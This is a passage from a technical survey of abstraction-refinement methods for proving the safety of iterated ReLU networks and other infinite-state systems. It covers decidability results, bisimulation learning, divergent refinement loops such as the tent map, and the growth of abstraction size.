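Monniaux proves that no algorithm can decide whether a program with linear arithmetic over the integers or rationals can be proved safe by an invariant consisting of one convex polyhedron for each program location. He turns a counter machine into a program that is safe whether or not the machine halts. If the machine halts, the program's run covers only a finite piece of the parabola, so a polyhedral invariant exists. If the machine runs forever, the ray argument rules one out. The problem is therefore undecidable even for programs known to be safe.

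Six numerical variables are enough for this result, and the cases with two to five are open. The theorem allows jumps, so, like the results on piecewise-affine maps, it does not transfer directly to ReLU networks.

*On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux et al., 2019) proves that even when invariants can be unions of polyhedra, their existence is undecidable for affine programs without conditions, though it is decidable for simple linear loops.

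*Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* (2022) explains that the existence of a polyhedral invariant becomes decidable if the analyst fixes the maximum number of faces, r, in advance. The unknown coefficients become variables in a single formula, which holds when the polyhedron contains the initial states, no transition leaves it, and it avoids the bad set. An algorithm for real arithmetic can then decide whether any coefficients satisfy the formula.

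A fixed template of this kind guarantees an answer, but a "no" applies only to that template, and a template with one more face might have been enough. The decision procedure is also far too slow for large formulas, so practical tools search heuristically.

### Bisimulation quotients

A bisimulation quotient is a much more demanding abstraction. Suppose each state carries a label, such as "bad" or "not bad". Two states are strongly bisimilar if they have the same label and each can match every step of the other with a step to a bisimilar state. The quotient's cells are the classes of bisimilar states. Every state in a cell can follow every transition out of that cell. Every abstract path from an initial cell therefore has a matching concrete run, so a finite quotient produces no false alarms.

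Even the simple map f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) on the non-negative numbers can have infinitely many bisimulation classes. Suppose the label marks the states below 1. The state 2.5 moves to 1.5 and then to 0.5, so it takes two steps to reach a marked state. In general, states with n ≤ x < n + 1 take exactly n steps. Two states with different values of n are not bisimilar, because after the smaller number of steps one is marked and the other is not. The classes are therefore the intervals [0, 1), [1, 2), [2, 3) and so on.

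The quotient can also be infinite when the state space is bounded. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x) doubles x but caps the result at 1. If the states from 1/2 upward are marked, states just above 1/4 need one step to reach a marked state, those just above 1/8 need two, and so on toward 0, so the quotient is infinite.

Proving safety usually takes far fewer cells than the quotient has. Suppose x starts between 3 and 5 under the map ReLU(x − 1), and states above 10 are bad. The quotient for this label is also infinite, but the two cells x ≤ 10 and x > 10 prove safety, because the map never increases x.

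A refinement loop may not stop even if a finite bisimulation quotient exists. If the loop starts from the partition given by the labels and splits each cell according to which of its states can enter another cell, it never divides a bisimulation class, so with k classes it stops after at most k − 1 splits. The loop of Clarke and colleagues instead splits cells by which states a run can reach from the initial set. This can divide a bisimulation class, so the k − 1 bound does not apply.

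### Ignoring the number of steps

Much of the detail in a strong quotient comes from counting steps. A stutter-insensitive bisimulation drops the step counts and keeps only which classes a run visits, in what order, and whether it stays in one forever. If the states below 1 are marked, ReLU(x − 1) then has only two classes, x < 1 and x ≥ 1. Every state in the upper class eventually moves to the lower one, and every state in the lower class stays there. This quotient cannot be used to check whether the system reaches a marked state after exactly three steps, but it preserves all linear temporal logic properties that do not refer to the next step.

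For a single safety property of a deterministic system, a finite quotient of this kind always exists, provided that runs remain in the bad set once they enter it. It needs at most three classes: the bad states, the states that will reach them, and the states that never will. This quotient is no more useful than the two-cell proof, because sorting the states into these classes requires solving the reachability problem for every state.

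More detailed labels can make even this quotient infinite. *Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024) gives the example of a countdown on the natural numbers with the labels "zero", "even" and "odd". This is again the map ReLU(x − 1), restricted to whole numbers. A larger starting number alternates between even and odd more times before reaching zero, so every number forms a class of its own.

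### Learning a quotient from samples

Abate and colleagues search for stutter-insensitive quotients by trial and error. Their method starts with a finite set of sample states and repeats the following steps:

1. A learner picks the coefficients of a decision tree, which sorts states into classes by linear inequalities. It also picks a successor for each class and a ranking function, which assigns a natural number to each state.
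2. A verifier looks for a state that breaks the rules. If a class has a different class as its successor, each of its states must either move there in one step or stay in its own class and drop to a lower rank. No run can then stay forever, because ranks cannot drop below zero.
3. If the verifier finds such a state, the method adds it to the samples and returns to the learner. If there is none, the tree describes a correct quotient of the whole system.

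Both components use a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic. For ReLU(x − 1) on whole numbers, the rank of a state in the upper class can be x.

One of the test programs repeatedly subtracts the smaller of two integers from the larger until they are equal. The learned tree separates unequal pairs of positive integers, for which the program eventually stops, from the unequal pairs for which it runs forever.

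The method's running time depends more on the size of the quotient than on the number of concrete states. On one clock-synchronization protocol, it took an average of 0.3 seconds with 250 states and 1.6 seconds with 250 million. It also finished on all 12 termination benchmarks, which use unbounded integers.

When no choice of coefficients fits the samples, the method adds a layer to the tree, which doubles the number of available classes. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to systems in which each state has at most a fixed number of successors. It gives two possible reasons for such a failure, which are that the system has no finite quotient or that it has one the template cannot express. The reason cannot be determined from the failure alone, so the method adds a layer in either case, and it can keep doing so forever if the system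 has no finite quotient.

The ranking functions also limit the method, because they stay affine however large the tree becomes. For example, a system with two counters a and b might count b down to 0, lower a by 1, restart b at a, and repeat until a reaches 0. This takes about a²/2 steps for a starting value a, but an affine rank that drops at every step allows only a number of steps proportional to the counters' starting values. More classes do not help, since a run that ends can pass through each class only once. Nonlinear templates could handle this example, but they make the solver's queries much harder and sometimes undecidable.

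Both implementations accept only integer states, so neither can yet analyze a neural dynamics model with real-valued coordinates. The 2024 paper leaves continuous states to future work.

### Systems on which the search must stop

Mathematicians have proved that a suitable procedure always stops for some classes of system. A trained continuous model has a real-valued state, a next state that depends on the current one, and runs with no time limit. Each guarantee below holds only when at least one of these features is absent or restricted.

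**Timed automata.** Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed that finitely many clock regions are enough to decide reachability for timed automata. Two states at the same location belong to the same region if their clocks agree on whole parts, the order of fractional parts, and which fractional parts are zero. Once a clock exceeds the largest constant in any guard, its exact value no longer matters, so the number of regions is finite. All clocks advance at the same rate, so states in one region pass through the same regions in the same order. This argument does not apply to neural differential equations, because their variables change at rates that depend on the state.

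**Initialized rectangular automata.** In a rectangular automaton, each variable changes at a rate within a fixed interval, and guards and resets are also intervals. It is initialized if every jump that changes the rate interval of a variable also resets that variable. Reachability is undecidable for rectangular automata in general but decidable for initialized ones.

In *Hybrid Automata-based CEGAR for Rectangular Hybrid Systems*, Prabhakar, Duggirala and colleagues abstract rectangular automata as initialized ones in a tool called Hare. Where a jump keeps a value that an initialized automaton would have to reset, the abstraction divides the possible values into boxes and lets the jump move to any point in the same box. A spurious counterexample then gives two sets of states that the boxes must separate. These sets are disjoint and compact (closed and bounded), so there is a positive distance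 between them. A box with a diagonal shorter than this distance cannot touch both sets, so finitely many boxes are enough to remove the counterexample.

In the paper's example, the two sets are √2/2 apart. The paper uses squares of side 1/2, but their diagonal is also √2/2, and one closed square touches both sets. Squares with any smaller side would avoid this.

Compactness guarantees a positive distance for each counterexample, but not a common lower bound for all of them. The distances can shrink toward zero as the loop continues, so the proof shows only that the loop is semi-complete. The proof also requires a counterexample to be a path through the automaton's locations rather than a single run, because a program can list all such paths but not all runs.

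They prove that two further loops always stop for automata that are already initialized. The first merges locations and jumps, and refinement splits them again, at most until it recovers the original automaton. The second drops variables or rescales them by whole-number factors. Refinement then restores variables or replaces a factor with one of its divisors, and both can happen only finitely often. These proofs rely on an existing decision procedure to check each abstraction, so termination depends partly on that procedure.

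An analyst could enclose a neural differential equation in a rectangular automaton by dividing the state space into boxes and bounding the network's output on each. The automaton would not be initialized, because a run that crosses into the next box changes its rate but keeps its position. The semi-completeness theorem would still apply, but an alarm might come from behavior that the enclosure allows and the network does not produce.

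**O-minimal systems.** A theory of the real numbers is o-minimal if every set of numbers it can define is a finite union of points and intervals. Gerardo Lafferriere, George Pappas and Shankar Sastry proved that a hybrid system has a finite bisimulation quotient if an o-minimal theory can define all the system's parts and every jump resets the continuous state independently of its old value. Real arithmetic with the exponential function is o-minimal and can define a single pass through a ReLU or tanh network.

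However, the condition on jumps rules out the usual neural controller, which updates its control value at regular intervals while the plant keeps its position. A neural differential equation without jumps meets that condition trivially, but the theory must also define its trajectories over unlimited time. No o-minimal theory can define a trajectory that spirals into an equilibrium, because such a trajectory crosses a line through the equilibrium infinitely often. This excludes damped oscillations, which are common in physical systems.

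Vinzent and colleagues apply their loop to states made of bounded integers, so the state space is finite and the loop stops as long as every refinement separates two states that shared a cell. It is not obvious that every refinement does this, because the loop tests only one candidate run. Besides the condition that splits the cell, the loop adds that condition's weakest preconditions, which describe the earlier states from which the same actions lead to a state that satisfies the condition. The proof relies on these preconditions.

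The refined abstraction can then track the condition from the beginning of the path. Either the run's initial state and the witness of the first transition are now in different cells, or two states that linked consecutive witnesses are. In both cases the loop has separated at least one new pair. According to the paper, the approach can in principle also handle continuous states. However, the termination theorem applies to a trained continuous model only after someone replaces the model's states with finitely many values.

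**Merged neurons.** Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, apply the loop to a network's neurons rather than to its states. To prove that an output never exceeds some limit, they first rewrite the network so that increasing a hidden neuron's value either always raises the output or always lowers it, depending on the neuron. They then merge neurons of the same type so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network stays within the limit, so does the original. If a counterexample is spurious, the loop splits a merged neuron again.

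Finitely many splits restore the full network, after which no counterexample is spurious. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the experiments have 300 hidden neurons each, and the rewriting at most quadruples this number, so the loop needs fewer than 1,200 splits. As with Hare, the proof assumes that the underlying verifier always finishes.

Trained ReLU networks satisfy these conditions without modification, even with real-valued inputs, because the argument depends on the number of neurons rather than the number of states. But it covers only a single pass through the network. For a run of k steps, one could chain k copies into a deeper network, but a run without a time limit has no corresponding finite network for the splits to restore.

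## How a loop can make progress forever

A refinement loop can run forever on a safe system even when two or three simple cells would prove it safe. Each iteration removes one counterexample and leaves a longer one. The tool can represent these cells, but its rule for splitting cells never produces them. Another splitting rule may finish immediately on the same system.

### The tent map

The tent map is the network T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) on the interval from 0 to 1. It doubles x up to 1/2 and equals 2 − 2x from there on. Let 2/3 be the only initial state and [0, 0.1] the bad set. Since T(2/3) = 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, the state stays at 2/3, outside the bad set, and the system is safe.

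Clarke and colleagues mention that a refinement loop can also work backward, using predecessors instead of successors. Suppose a backward loop starts with two cells, the bad set and everything else. The second cell contains 2/3, and it has a transition to the bad set because states near 1 move there. The loop therefore splits off the preimage of the bad set, which is the set of all states that move into it in one step. It then splits off the preimage of that preimage, and so on.

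| Steps | States that are in the bad set after this many steps | Nearest to 2/3 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0.1] | 0.1 | 0.567 |
| 1 | [0, 0.05], [0.95, 1] | 0.95 | 0.283 |
| 2 | [0, 0.025], [0.475, 0.525], [0.975, 1] | 0.525 | 0.142 |
| 3 | [0, 0.0125], [0.2375, 0.2625], [0.4875, 0.5125], [0.7375, 0.7625], [0.9875, 1] | 0.7375 | 0.071 |

The distance halves each time because a state y has two preimages, y/2 and 1 − y/2, and the second is half as far from 2/3 as y is. The distance never becomes zero, so after every round, the cell that contains 2/3 also contains states that need one more step to reach the bad set than any state the loop has removed. Model checking then returns a path one step longer, and this repeats forever.

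Splitting by successors needs only one refinement when it starts from the same two cells. Validation starts at 2/3, whose only successor is itself, so the loop puts this state in its own cell, which has no transitions to other cells.

Halving the cells of a grid fails just like the backward loop, because a proof has to separate 2/3 from all the states around it. Dangerous states come arbitrarily close to 2/3 on both sides, so every interval of positive width that contains 2/3 also contains some of them.

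A loop can also diverge on systems that, unlike the tent map, have a safety margin. One example is the single neuron ReLU(2x − 1), with initial states from 0.5 to 0.9 and bad states from 2 upward. Every run from an initial state falls to 0. The successive preimages of the bad set are x ≥ 1.5, x ≥ 1.25, x ≥ 1.125 and so on, and their bounds approach 1 without reaching it. The backward loop never stops here either, even if the initial set has its own cell, because the state 0.5 moves to 0, which shares a cell with states just above 1. Yet the single inequality x ≤ 1 proves safety, and every initial state is at least 0.1 away from the nearest state that leads to the bad set.

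*Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) gives two conditions under which a related algorithm always finds an invariant if the system is safe. First, there must be a number d such that every state that can reach the bad set can do so within d steps. Second, the algorithm's sequence of candidate invariants must eventually stop changing. Both examples above violate the first condition, since states close to 2/3, or just above 1, can take arbitrarily many steps to reach the bad set. According to the chapter, infinite-state systems typically violate these conditions, although the algorithm tends to do well on them in practice.

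Preimages can also stabilize quickly. König and colleagues work backward with weakest preconditions. In their example, which appends elements to lists, the second precondition is equivalent to the first, and one refinement is enough.

### When exact successors are the problem

Forward splitting can diverge too. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with Douglas Hofstadter's MU-puzzle, which asks whether the string MI can turn into MU under four rules:

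- If a string ends in I, add a U at the end.
- Repeat everything after the M.
- Replace III with U.
- Delete UU.

The states are strings, so there are infinitely many. The initial abstraction sorts them by the remainder when the number of I's is divided by 3. Strings with remainder 1, such as MI, form one cell, and those with remainder 0 or 2 form the other. MU has no I's, so it belongs to the second cell. Model checking finds a one-step path from the first cell to the second, but the path is spurious because MI can only become MIU or MII in one step, neither of which is MU.

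According to Clarke and colleagues, the loop never ends if it refines with exact successors. They therefore use a much coarser operator, which treats a string as a possible successor of s if its number of I's has the same remainder modulo 3 as that of s, or twice that remainder (again modulo 3). This covers all four rules, since repeating the string doubles the number of I's and the other rules leave the remainder unchanged. The loop then splits the second cell into remainder 0 and remainder 2. Doubling 1 gives 2, and doubling 2 gives 4, which has remainder 1, so remainder 0 is unreachable and the loop stops after one refinement.

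The coarser operator works because it ignores every feature of a string except the one that matters. The initial cells and the operator already contain that feature, so the loop did not discover it. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the cells and operator well can take considerable insight.

### Counting loops in software

Tools that verify C programs usually define their cells by predicates such as x = 0, and add new predicates when a counterexample is spurious. In *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement*, Jhala and McMillan show how this can go on forever. Their program copies two inputs, i and j, into x and y. It lowers both copies by 1 until x is 0, then checks that y is also 0 if i and j were equal. A path that skips the loop yields predicates such as x = 0 and y = 0. A path that goes around once adds x = 1 and y = 1, and longer paths keep adding larger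 constants. The three predicates i = j, x = 0 and x = y would have been enough.

The loop learns one number at a time because each counterexample has a fixed length. Jhala and McMillan make it generalize by restricting the formulas it may use. They start from interpolants. If an infeasible path is split in two at any point, an interpolant is a formula that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and mentions only variables that both parts share. In an example from *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, the first part is y ≥ 1 and z ≥ x + 2y + 2, and the second is x ≥ 0 and z ≤ 2. The interpolant z ≥ x + 4 drops y and still contradicts the second part.

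A path usually has many interpolants. After one trip around the loop above, a solver might return x = i − 1 and y = j − 1, which is correct but useful only for that trip. Jhala and McMillan therefore allow only constants up to some k, starting with k = 0. Without the constant 1, the solver has to find something like "if i = j, then x = y", which holds after any number of trips. If a path has no interpolant within this limit, the procedure raises k by 1.

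This procedure always finds a proof if some finite set of predicates is enough to build one. Each language in the sequence contains finitely many predicates, so the loop cannot add new ones forever without raising k. If all the predicates of a proof belong to the language for k = m, every spurious path has an interpolant in that language, so k never exceeds m.

Jhala and McMillan tested the idea on 13 small C programs that they wrote to require nontrivial loop invariants. The model checker Blast verified 8 of them with unrestricted interpolants and 12 with the restriction. Two tools that use weakest preconditions verified none. The remaining program needed the constant 200, and Blast timed out before k reached that value. The remedy works on programs designed to cause divergence, but this test doesn't measure how common such programs are.

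Restricted languages also have a drawback. Terauchi and Unno point out in *Relaxed Stratification* that deciding whether a proof exists in a given finite language is hard for many theories used in practice. They relax the restriction while keeping the completeness guarantee.

Another remedy is to generalize the counterexample. In *Path Invariants*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2007) consider a loop that runs n times and each time adds 1 to one of two totals, a and b, and 2 to the other. The program then checks that a + b = 3n. Ordinary refinement can run forever on this program, adding the predicates i = k, a = k and b = 2k in round k, where i counts the trips through the loop. Beyer and colleagues instead extract the part of the program that the counterexample passes through, including the loop itself. An invariant generator applied to this fragment finds a + b = 3i, which rules out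 counterexamples with any number of trips through the loop. The fragment is usually much smaller than the full program, so methods too slow for the full program can still work on it.

### A guarantee relative to an oracle

A third remedy is widening, which enlarges a set so that the search settles sooner. For example, if a loop increases x and the current set is 0 ≤ x ≤ n, dropping the upper bound leaves x ≥ 0, which further increases in x cannot change. It is hard to know which constraints to drop and when.

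No method can succeed on every correct program, so in *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking*, Ball, Podelski and Rajamani judge refinement against a hypothetical method. This method computes preimages of the error states step by step, and after each step an oracle chooses which conditions to drop. They prove that whenever some sequence of choices lets the hypothetical method succeed, a refinement loop that takes its predicates from preimages also succeeds, without an oracle.

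The proof depends on the loop computing preimages by replacing each variable in a formula with the expression that the program assigns to it. The competitor does the same to formulas from which it has dropped some conditions, so every condition in its final invariant eventually appears among the loop's predicates. Model checking considers every combination of these predicates using "and" and "or", including every result the oracle could have produced.

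The corresponding guarantee fails for predicates taken from successors. The counterexample of Ball and colleagues is a program that first counts x upward from 0 forever. The code after this loop requires y = 25 and then y ≠ 25, and a second endless loop comes between this contradiction and the error. An oracle working forward can get past the first loop by dropping all conditions on x, but forward refinement produces x = 0, x = 1, x = 2 and so on, and never reaches the contradiction. Backward refinement succeeds after four rounds. It must keep plainly false conditions, such as −1 = 0, because they let the substitutions continue past the second loop.

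The guarantee depends on where the predicates come from. A forward search also has it if backward refinement supplies the predicates. Ball and colleagues left open whether any purely forward refinement has the same guarantee.

The tent map does not contradict their theorem, because no oracle could succeed on it. No bound in the preimages equals 2/3, so any set built from these bounds that excludes 2/3 also excludes a small interval around it, and some states in that interval reach the bad set. The theorem only compares two methods, so it gives no guarantee where both fail. Jhala and McMillan's guarantee is stronger, since it covers every proof that finitely many predicates can express, whether or not those predicates appear in preimages.

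### Which remedies work for neural maps

A tool can cut out and analyze a C program's named counters, branches and loops, but an iterated network has only one loop, which reapplies the whole network. Its weights are long decimals with no individual meaning.

One simple remedy from software also works for neural networks without changes. Ball and colleagues note that forward refinement succeeds on their example if it splits each equality into two inequalities, so that x = 0 becomes x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1, which adds 1 to any number, shows why this helps. Suppose it starts at 0 and the states from −1.5 to −0.5 are bad. Forward splitting isolates the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, one per iteration. The remaining cell always contains both the next number and some negative states that lead to the bad set, so the loop never stops. If the loop instead splits at x = 1 into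 the states below, at and above 1, it stops after one refinement, because no run leaves the cell x > 1.

Widening doesn't need loop syntax either, because it only extrapolates from a sequence of sets. For ReLU(2x − 1), a tool could detect that the bounds 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 approach 1 and check whether x ≤ 1 is an invariant. As long as the tool checks its guess, a wrong one only wastes time. Dropping the bound, as in the method of Ball and colleagues, would be too coarse here because it would make every state look dangerous, including the initial ones.

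Restricted languages work in principle. If the loop may use only fractions with denominators up to k, the boundary 2/3 becomes available at k = 3, and for long enough paths x = 2/3 is the only adequate interpolant that uses only these fractions. But Jhala and McMillan chose small constants because loop invariants in programs rarely contain large ones, and there is no similar reason to expect round numbers in the invariants of a trained network. Their prover also handles only bounds on single variables and on differences between two variables, while networks need weighted sums of many variables. They write that it is unclear which language would suit richer arithmetic.

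Path invariants lose the most effectiveness, because the fragment that a counterexample passes through is the entire network. A tool could use the network's linear pieces in place of program branches. In the tent map, the long spurious paths take nearly all their steps on the piece 2 − 2x. An invariant generator that treated this piece as a loop could find its fixed point, 2/3. Larger networks may have far too many pieces to list, so the tool would have to consider only those that a counterexample visits.

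A tool can also search for an invariant directly. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) passes a box of states through the network one layer at a time and proves that the resulting box contains all true successors. If that box lies inside the original one, the original box is an invariant. For ReLU(2x − 1), the box from 0 to 0.9 maps to the box from 0 to 0.8, which proves safety in one step. But with more neurons, the computed box can be much larger than the true set of successors.

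### Stalling on one counterexample

In the divergent examples above, every iteration removed its counterexample. A loop that over-approximates successors does not guarantee this. If the computed sets never become empty along a spurious path, validation cannot refute the path, so the loop has no transition to delete and model checking can return the same path again.

The tent map shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a tool stores the initial state 2/3 as an interval extending 0.001 to either side. T doubles distances on states above 1/2, so the exact image of the interval is twice as wide. Layer-by-layer boxes instead bound 2·ReLU(x) and 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) separately and then subtract, as if the two neurons could have different inputs. The widths of the two bounds add, so the interval becomes 2 + 4 = 6 times as wide.

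| Step | Exact image of the interval | Layer-by-layer box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.666 to 0.668 | 0.666 to 0.668 |
| 1 | 0.665 to 0.669 | 0.661 to 0.673 |
| 2 | 0.663 to 0.671 | 0.631 to 0.703 |
| 3 | 0.659 to 0.675 | 0.451 to 0.883 |
| 4 | 0.651 to 0.683 | −0.629 to 1.765 |

At step 4 the box covers the whole state space, including the bad set. The tool therefore cannot refute an abstract path that enters the bad set at that step, although the real run is still at 2/3. With exact images of the same interval, the tool could refute such paths up to step 9. Storing 2/3 in double precision delays the boxes' failure only until about step 20.

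Clarke and colleagues accept that their algorithm may end with a counterexample that it cannot refute. Their coarse method for computing successors finds the smallest distance between the target cell and any trajectory from the current set. It returns the empty set if that distance is positive and the whole target cell otherwise. A tighter method encloses the trajectories in polyhedra. If this method also fails to rule out a path, they suspect that the system has a very small safety margin and suggest redesigning it.

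*Numerical Simulation guided Lazy Abstraction Refinement for Nonlinear Hybrid Automata* (Jha) uses simulation to choose the next split. The tool simulates the real system from the starting point of the abstract run and measures how far the simulation diverges from that run. It then refines the locations where the abstraction represents the system poorly, so it can improve the abstraction without first proving the path spurious. The simulation can also confirm a real counterexample if it satisfies every condition along the path by some margin.

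A single refinement can also fail to remove a counterexample when the loop merges neurons instead of states. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) undoes the merging steps that seem to cause the most error on the current counterexample, but undoing one step may not remove it. The finite number of merged neurons limits how many times the loop can refine, as in the loop of Elboher and colleagues.

### How errors build up over repeated passes

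The error compounds because each step starts from the whole computed set, including parts that no run can reach. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) gives an example from Polar, a tool that approximates the controller with a polynomial plus an error interval. Between the third and fourth steps, the interval for the network grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, while the interval for the plant grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46, so most of the error came from the network.

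*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) named this accumulation as an open challenge and suggested computing the states reachable after several steps directly. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls this symbolic analysis, as opposed to concrete analysis, which computes a new set after each step. In the tent map, two steps near 2/3 combine into the single formula 4x − 2. A tool that uses this formula widens the interval by a factor of 4, whereas two rounds of boxes widen it by a factor of 36.

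The tighter sets take more computation. *Polyhedral Enclosures* identifies scalability as the main difficulty of symbolic analysis, and *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) also describes symbolic analysis as more demanding than working step by step. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) explains that over-approximated preimages accumulate error in the same way when working backward, and it too considers several steps together to limit this.

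Exact sets would refute every spurious path, but their descriptions grow with the length of the path. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the size of an exact description grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs, counted over all time steps. A ReLU is unstable if its input can be either positive or negative. To keep the description below a chosen size, the method replaces the graphs of some unstable ReLUs with triangles that contain them. This makes it practical for the tool to follow longer paths, but the triangles admit extra states, which can prevent the tool from refuting a spurious path.

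## How fast the abstraction grows

A refinement loop that would eventually stop can run out of memory first. How soon this happens depends on how the loop divides the state space, how many dimensions the space has, and how strongly the dynamics separate nearby states.

### Grids, splits and predicates

A uniform grid with N intervals along each of n coordinates has Nⁿ cells, and halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ. With 100 intervals per coordinate, the grid has a million cells in three dimensions and a trillion in six. Halving the cell width once raises these numbers to 8 million and 64 trillion.

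Splitting along a counterexample usually adds far fewer cells than halving the grid. A shortest path with m transitions has m − 1 different cells between its first and last, and the loop splits each of them at most once, so an iteration adds fewer than m cells. A thousand iterations on paths of 20 transitions add at most 19,000 cells, while a single halving of the million-cell grid adds 7 million. But a path can run through almost every cell, and then one iteration nearly doubles the number of cells. No general formula gives the number of iterations the loop will need.

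The memory required can grow much faster than the number of cells. In the tent map, the states that are in the bad set after k steps form 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 intervals. The backward loop adds only one cell per round, but by round 20 it is handling a set of 524,289 intervals. A tool that allows only convex cells would have to store each interval separately.

With P predicates, there are 2ᴾ combinations of truth values and therefore up to 2ᴾ abstract states. Most combinations are usually impossible. For example, P upper bounds on a single variable produce only P + 1 cells. If the predicates are linear inequalities in n variables, the number of cells with positive volume is at most

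C(P, 0) + C(P, 1) + … + C(P, n),

where C(P, i) is the number of ways to choose i predicates out of P. The formula comes from adding the boundaries one at a time. In the plane, a new line crosses each of the k existing lines at most once. The crossings divide it into at most k + 1 segments, and each segment cuts one region in two. Three lines therefore make at most 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 regions, one fewer than 2³. For 64 predicates in three dimensions, the bound is 43,745, while 2⁶⁴ is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A run may be able to reach only a few of these cells, but the tool needs many solver calls to find out which ones.

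### How accuracy depends on the horizon

Suppose one step of the dynamics increases the distance between two states by at most a factor of L, the Lipschitz constant, where distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. Two states in a cell of width w are then at most Lᵀ·w apart after T steps. To keep this below an allowed error e, the width can be at most e/Lᵀ. If the state space has width D in every coordinate, a uniform grid needs about

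(D·Lᵀ / e)ⁿ cells.

For n = 3, L = 1.5, T = 10, D = 1 and e = 0.05, the factor Lᵀ is about 57.7. The grid needs about 1,153 intervals per coordinate, or about 1.5 billion cells in total. Extending the horizon by one step multiplies the number of cells by 1.5³, or about 3.4, and adding a fourth dimension would multiply it by about 1,153.

This formula accounts only for uncertainty about the initial state. An abstract path can also jump to another point in its cell at every step, adding an error of at most w. After T steps, the path can be up to w·(1 + L + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) away from the real run with the same starting point. In the example, this distance is almost twice Lᵀ·w, so a grid that allows for the jumps needs about 12 billion cells.

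If L is below 1, this sum never exceeds w/(1 − L), however long the run. With L = 0.9 and the other values unchanged, 200 intervals per coordinate are enough for any horizon, for a total of 8 million cells.

For L above 1, the estimate is a worst case because it assumes that the dynamics stretch distances by the full factor L everywhere, in every direction and at every step. It also requires the same accuracy throughout the state space, even in parts that no run reaches or that are far from the bad set. The estimate can therefore be far too high. In the first worked example, the map with slopes −1 and 8 has a Lipschitz constant of 8, so for ten steps and e = 0.05 the formula requires over 21 billion cells per unit of length. The refinement loop needed four cells in total and proved safety for runs of any length, because the runs from A never reach the part with slope 8.

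### Transitions

An abstraction with K cells can have up to K² transitions. On a grid the number is usually much smaller, because the image of a cell of width w fits into a box of width L·w. For L = 1.5, such a box overlaps at most three cells per coordinate, and so at most 27 cells in three dimensions. The grid with 1.5 billion cells could therefore have about 41 billion transitions. Storing the target of each as a four-byte number would take more than 160 gigabytes.

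Halving the cell width in n dimensions leaves the number of successors per cell roughly unchanged, so the numbers of cells and transitions both grow by a factor of 2ⁿ. Loose enclosures make the graph denser. A computed box six cells wide can overlap seven cells per coordinate, or 343 cells in three dimensions.

In *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions*, Weber, Rungger and Reissig (2017) derive a formula that predicts the number of transitions from the cells' proportions. They then choose the proportions that minimize that number while keeping each cell's volume fixed. This reduces the number of transitions per cell, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension.

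### What the network's linear regions add

A ReLU neuron switches on or off where its input crosses zero. For a neuron in the first layer, these points form a hyperplane in the state space. A first layer of m neurons therefore divides the space as m linear predicates do, and the same formula applies. With 64 neurons and three inputs, there are at most 43,745 linear regions, and the layer computes a single affine function on each.

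Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, note that randomly chosen hyperplanes reach this maximum, which is close to mⁿ/n! when m is much larger than n. Limits on temperature or speed do not lower the maximum, because a suitable layer can fit all the regions into a bounded domain (*On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network*, 2020).

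The number of regions in a given network is hard to determine. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six different definitions of a linear region in the literature. For one example network with six hidden neurons, the definitions give counts between 3 and 7. Under all six, exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is hard.

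Running a network for T steps is equivalent to running T copies of it joined end to end, as *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) points out. The usual upper bounds for deep networks, which *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) surveys, assume that each layer cuts every existing region into as many pieces as possible, so the bounds for the individual layers multiply. For the network with 64 neurons, this gives an upper bound of 1.9 billion regions after two steps and about 2.6 × 10⁴⁶ after ten. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also cites a lower bound on the maximum number of regions. That bound is a product over the layers too, so some deep networks do have exponentially many regions. The tent map has only two neurons, but k steps of it have 2ᵏ linear pieces, more than a million for k = 20.

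Typical networks seem to stay far below the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, under certain conditions, a network with m neurons in total has on average at most (c·m)ⁿ/n! regions per unit of volume, where c does not depend directly on the depth. They also trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near m²/2 and changed little during training.

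If the same estimate held for ten steps of the 64-neuron network, the abstraction would have about 44 million regions instead of 10⁴⁶. But the theorem assumes that no two connections share a weight, and an iterated network reuses all its weights at every step. It also assumes bounded gradients, and gradients over T steps can grow like Lᵀ. The result is therefore good evidence about a single pass, but it doesn't show that long runs have few regions.

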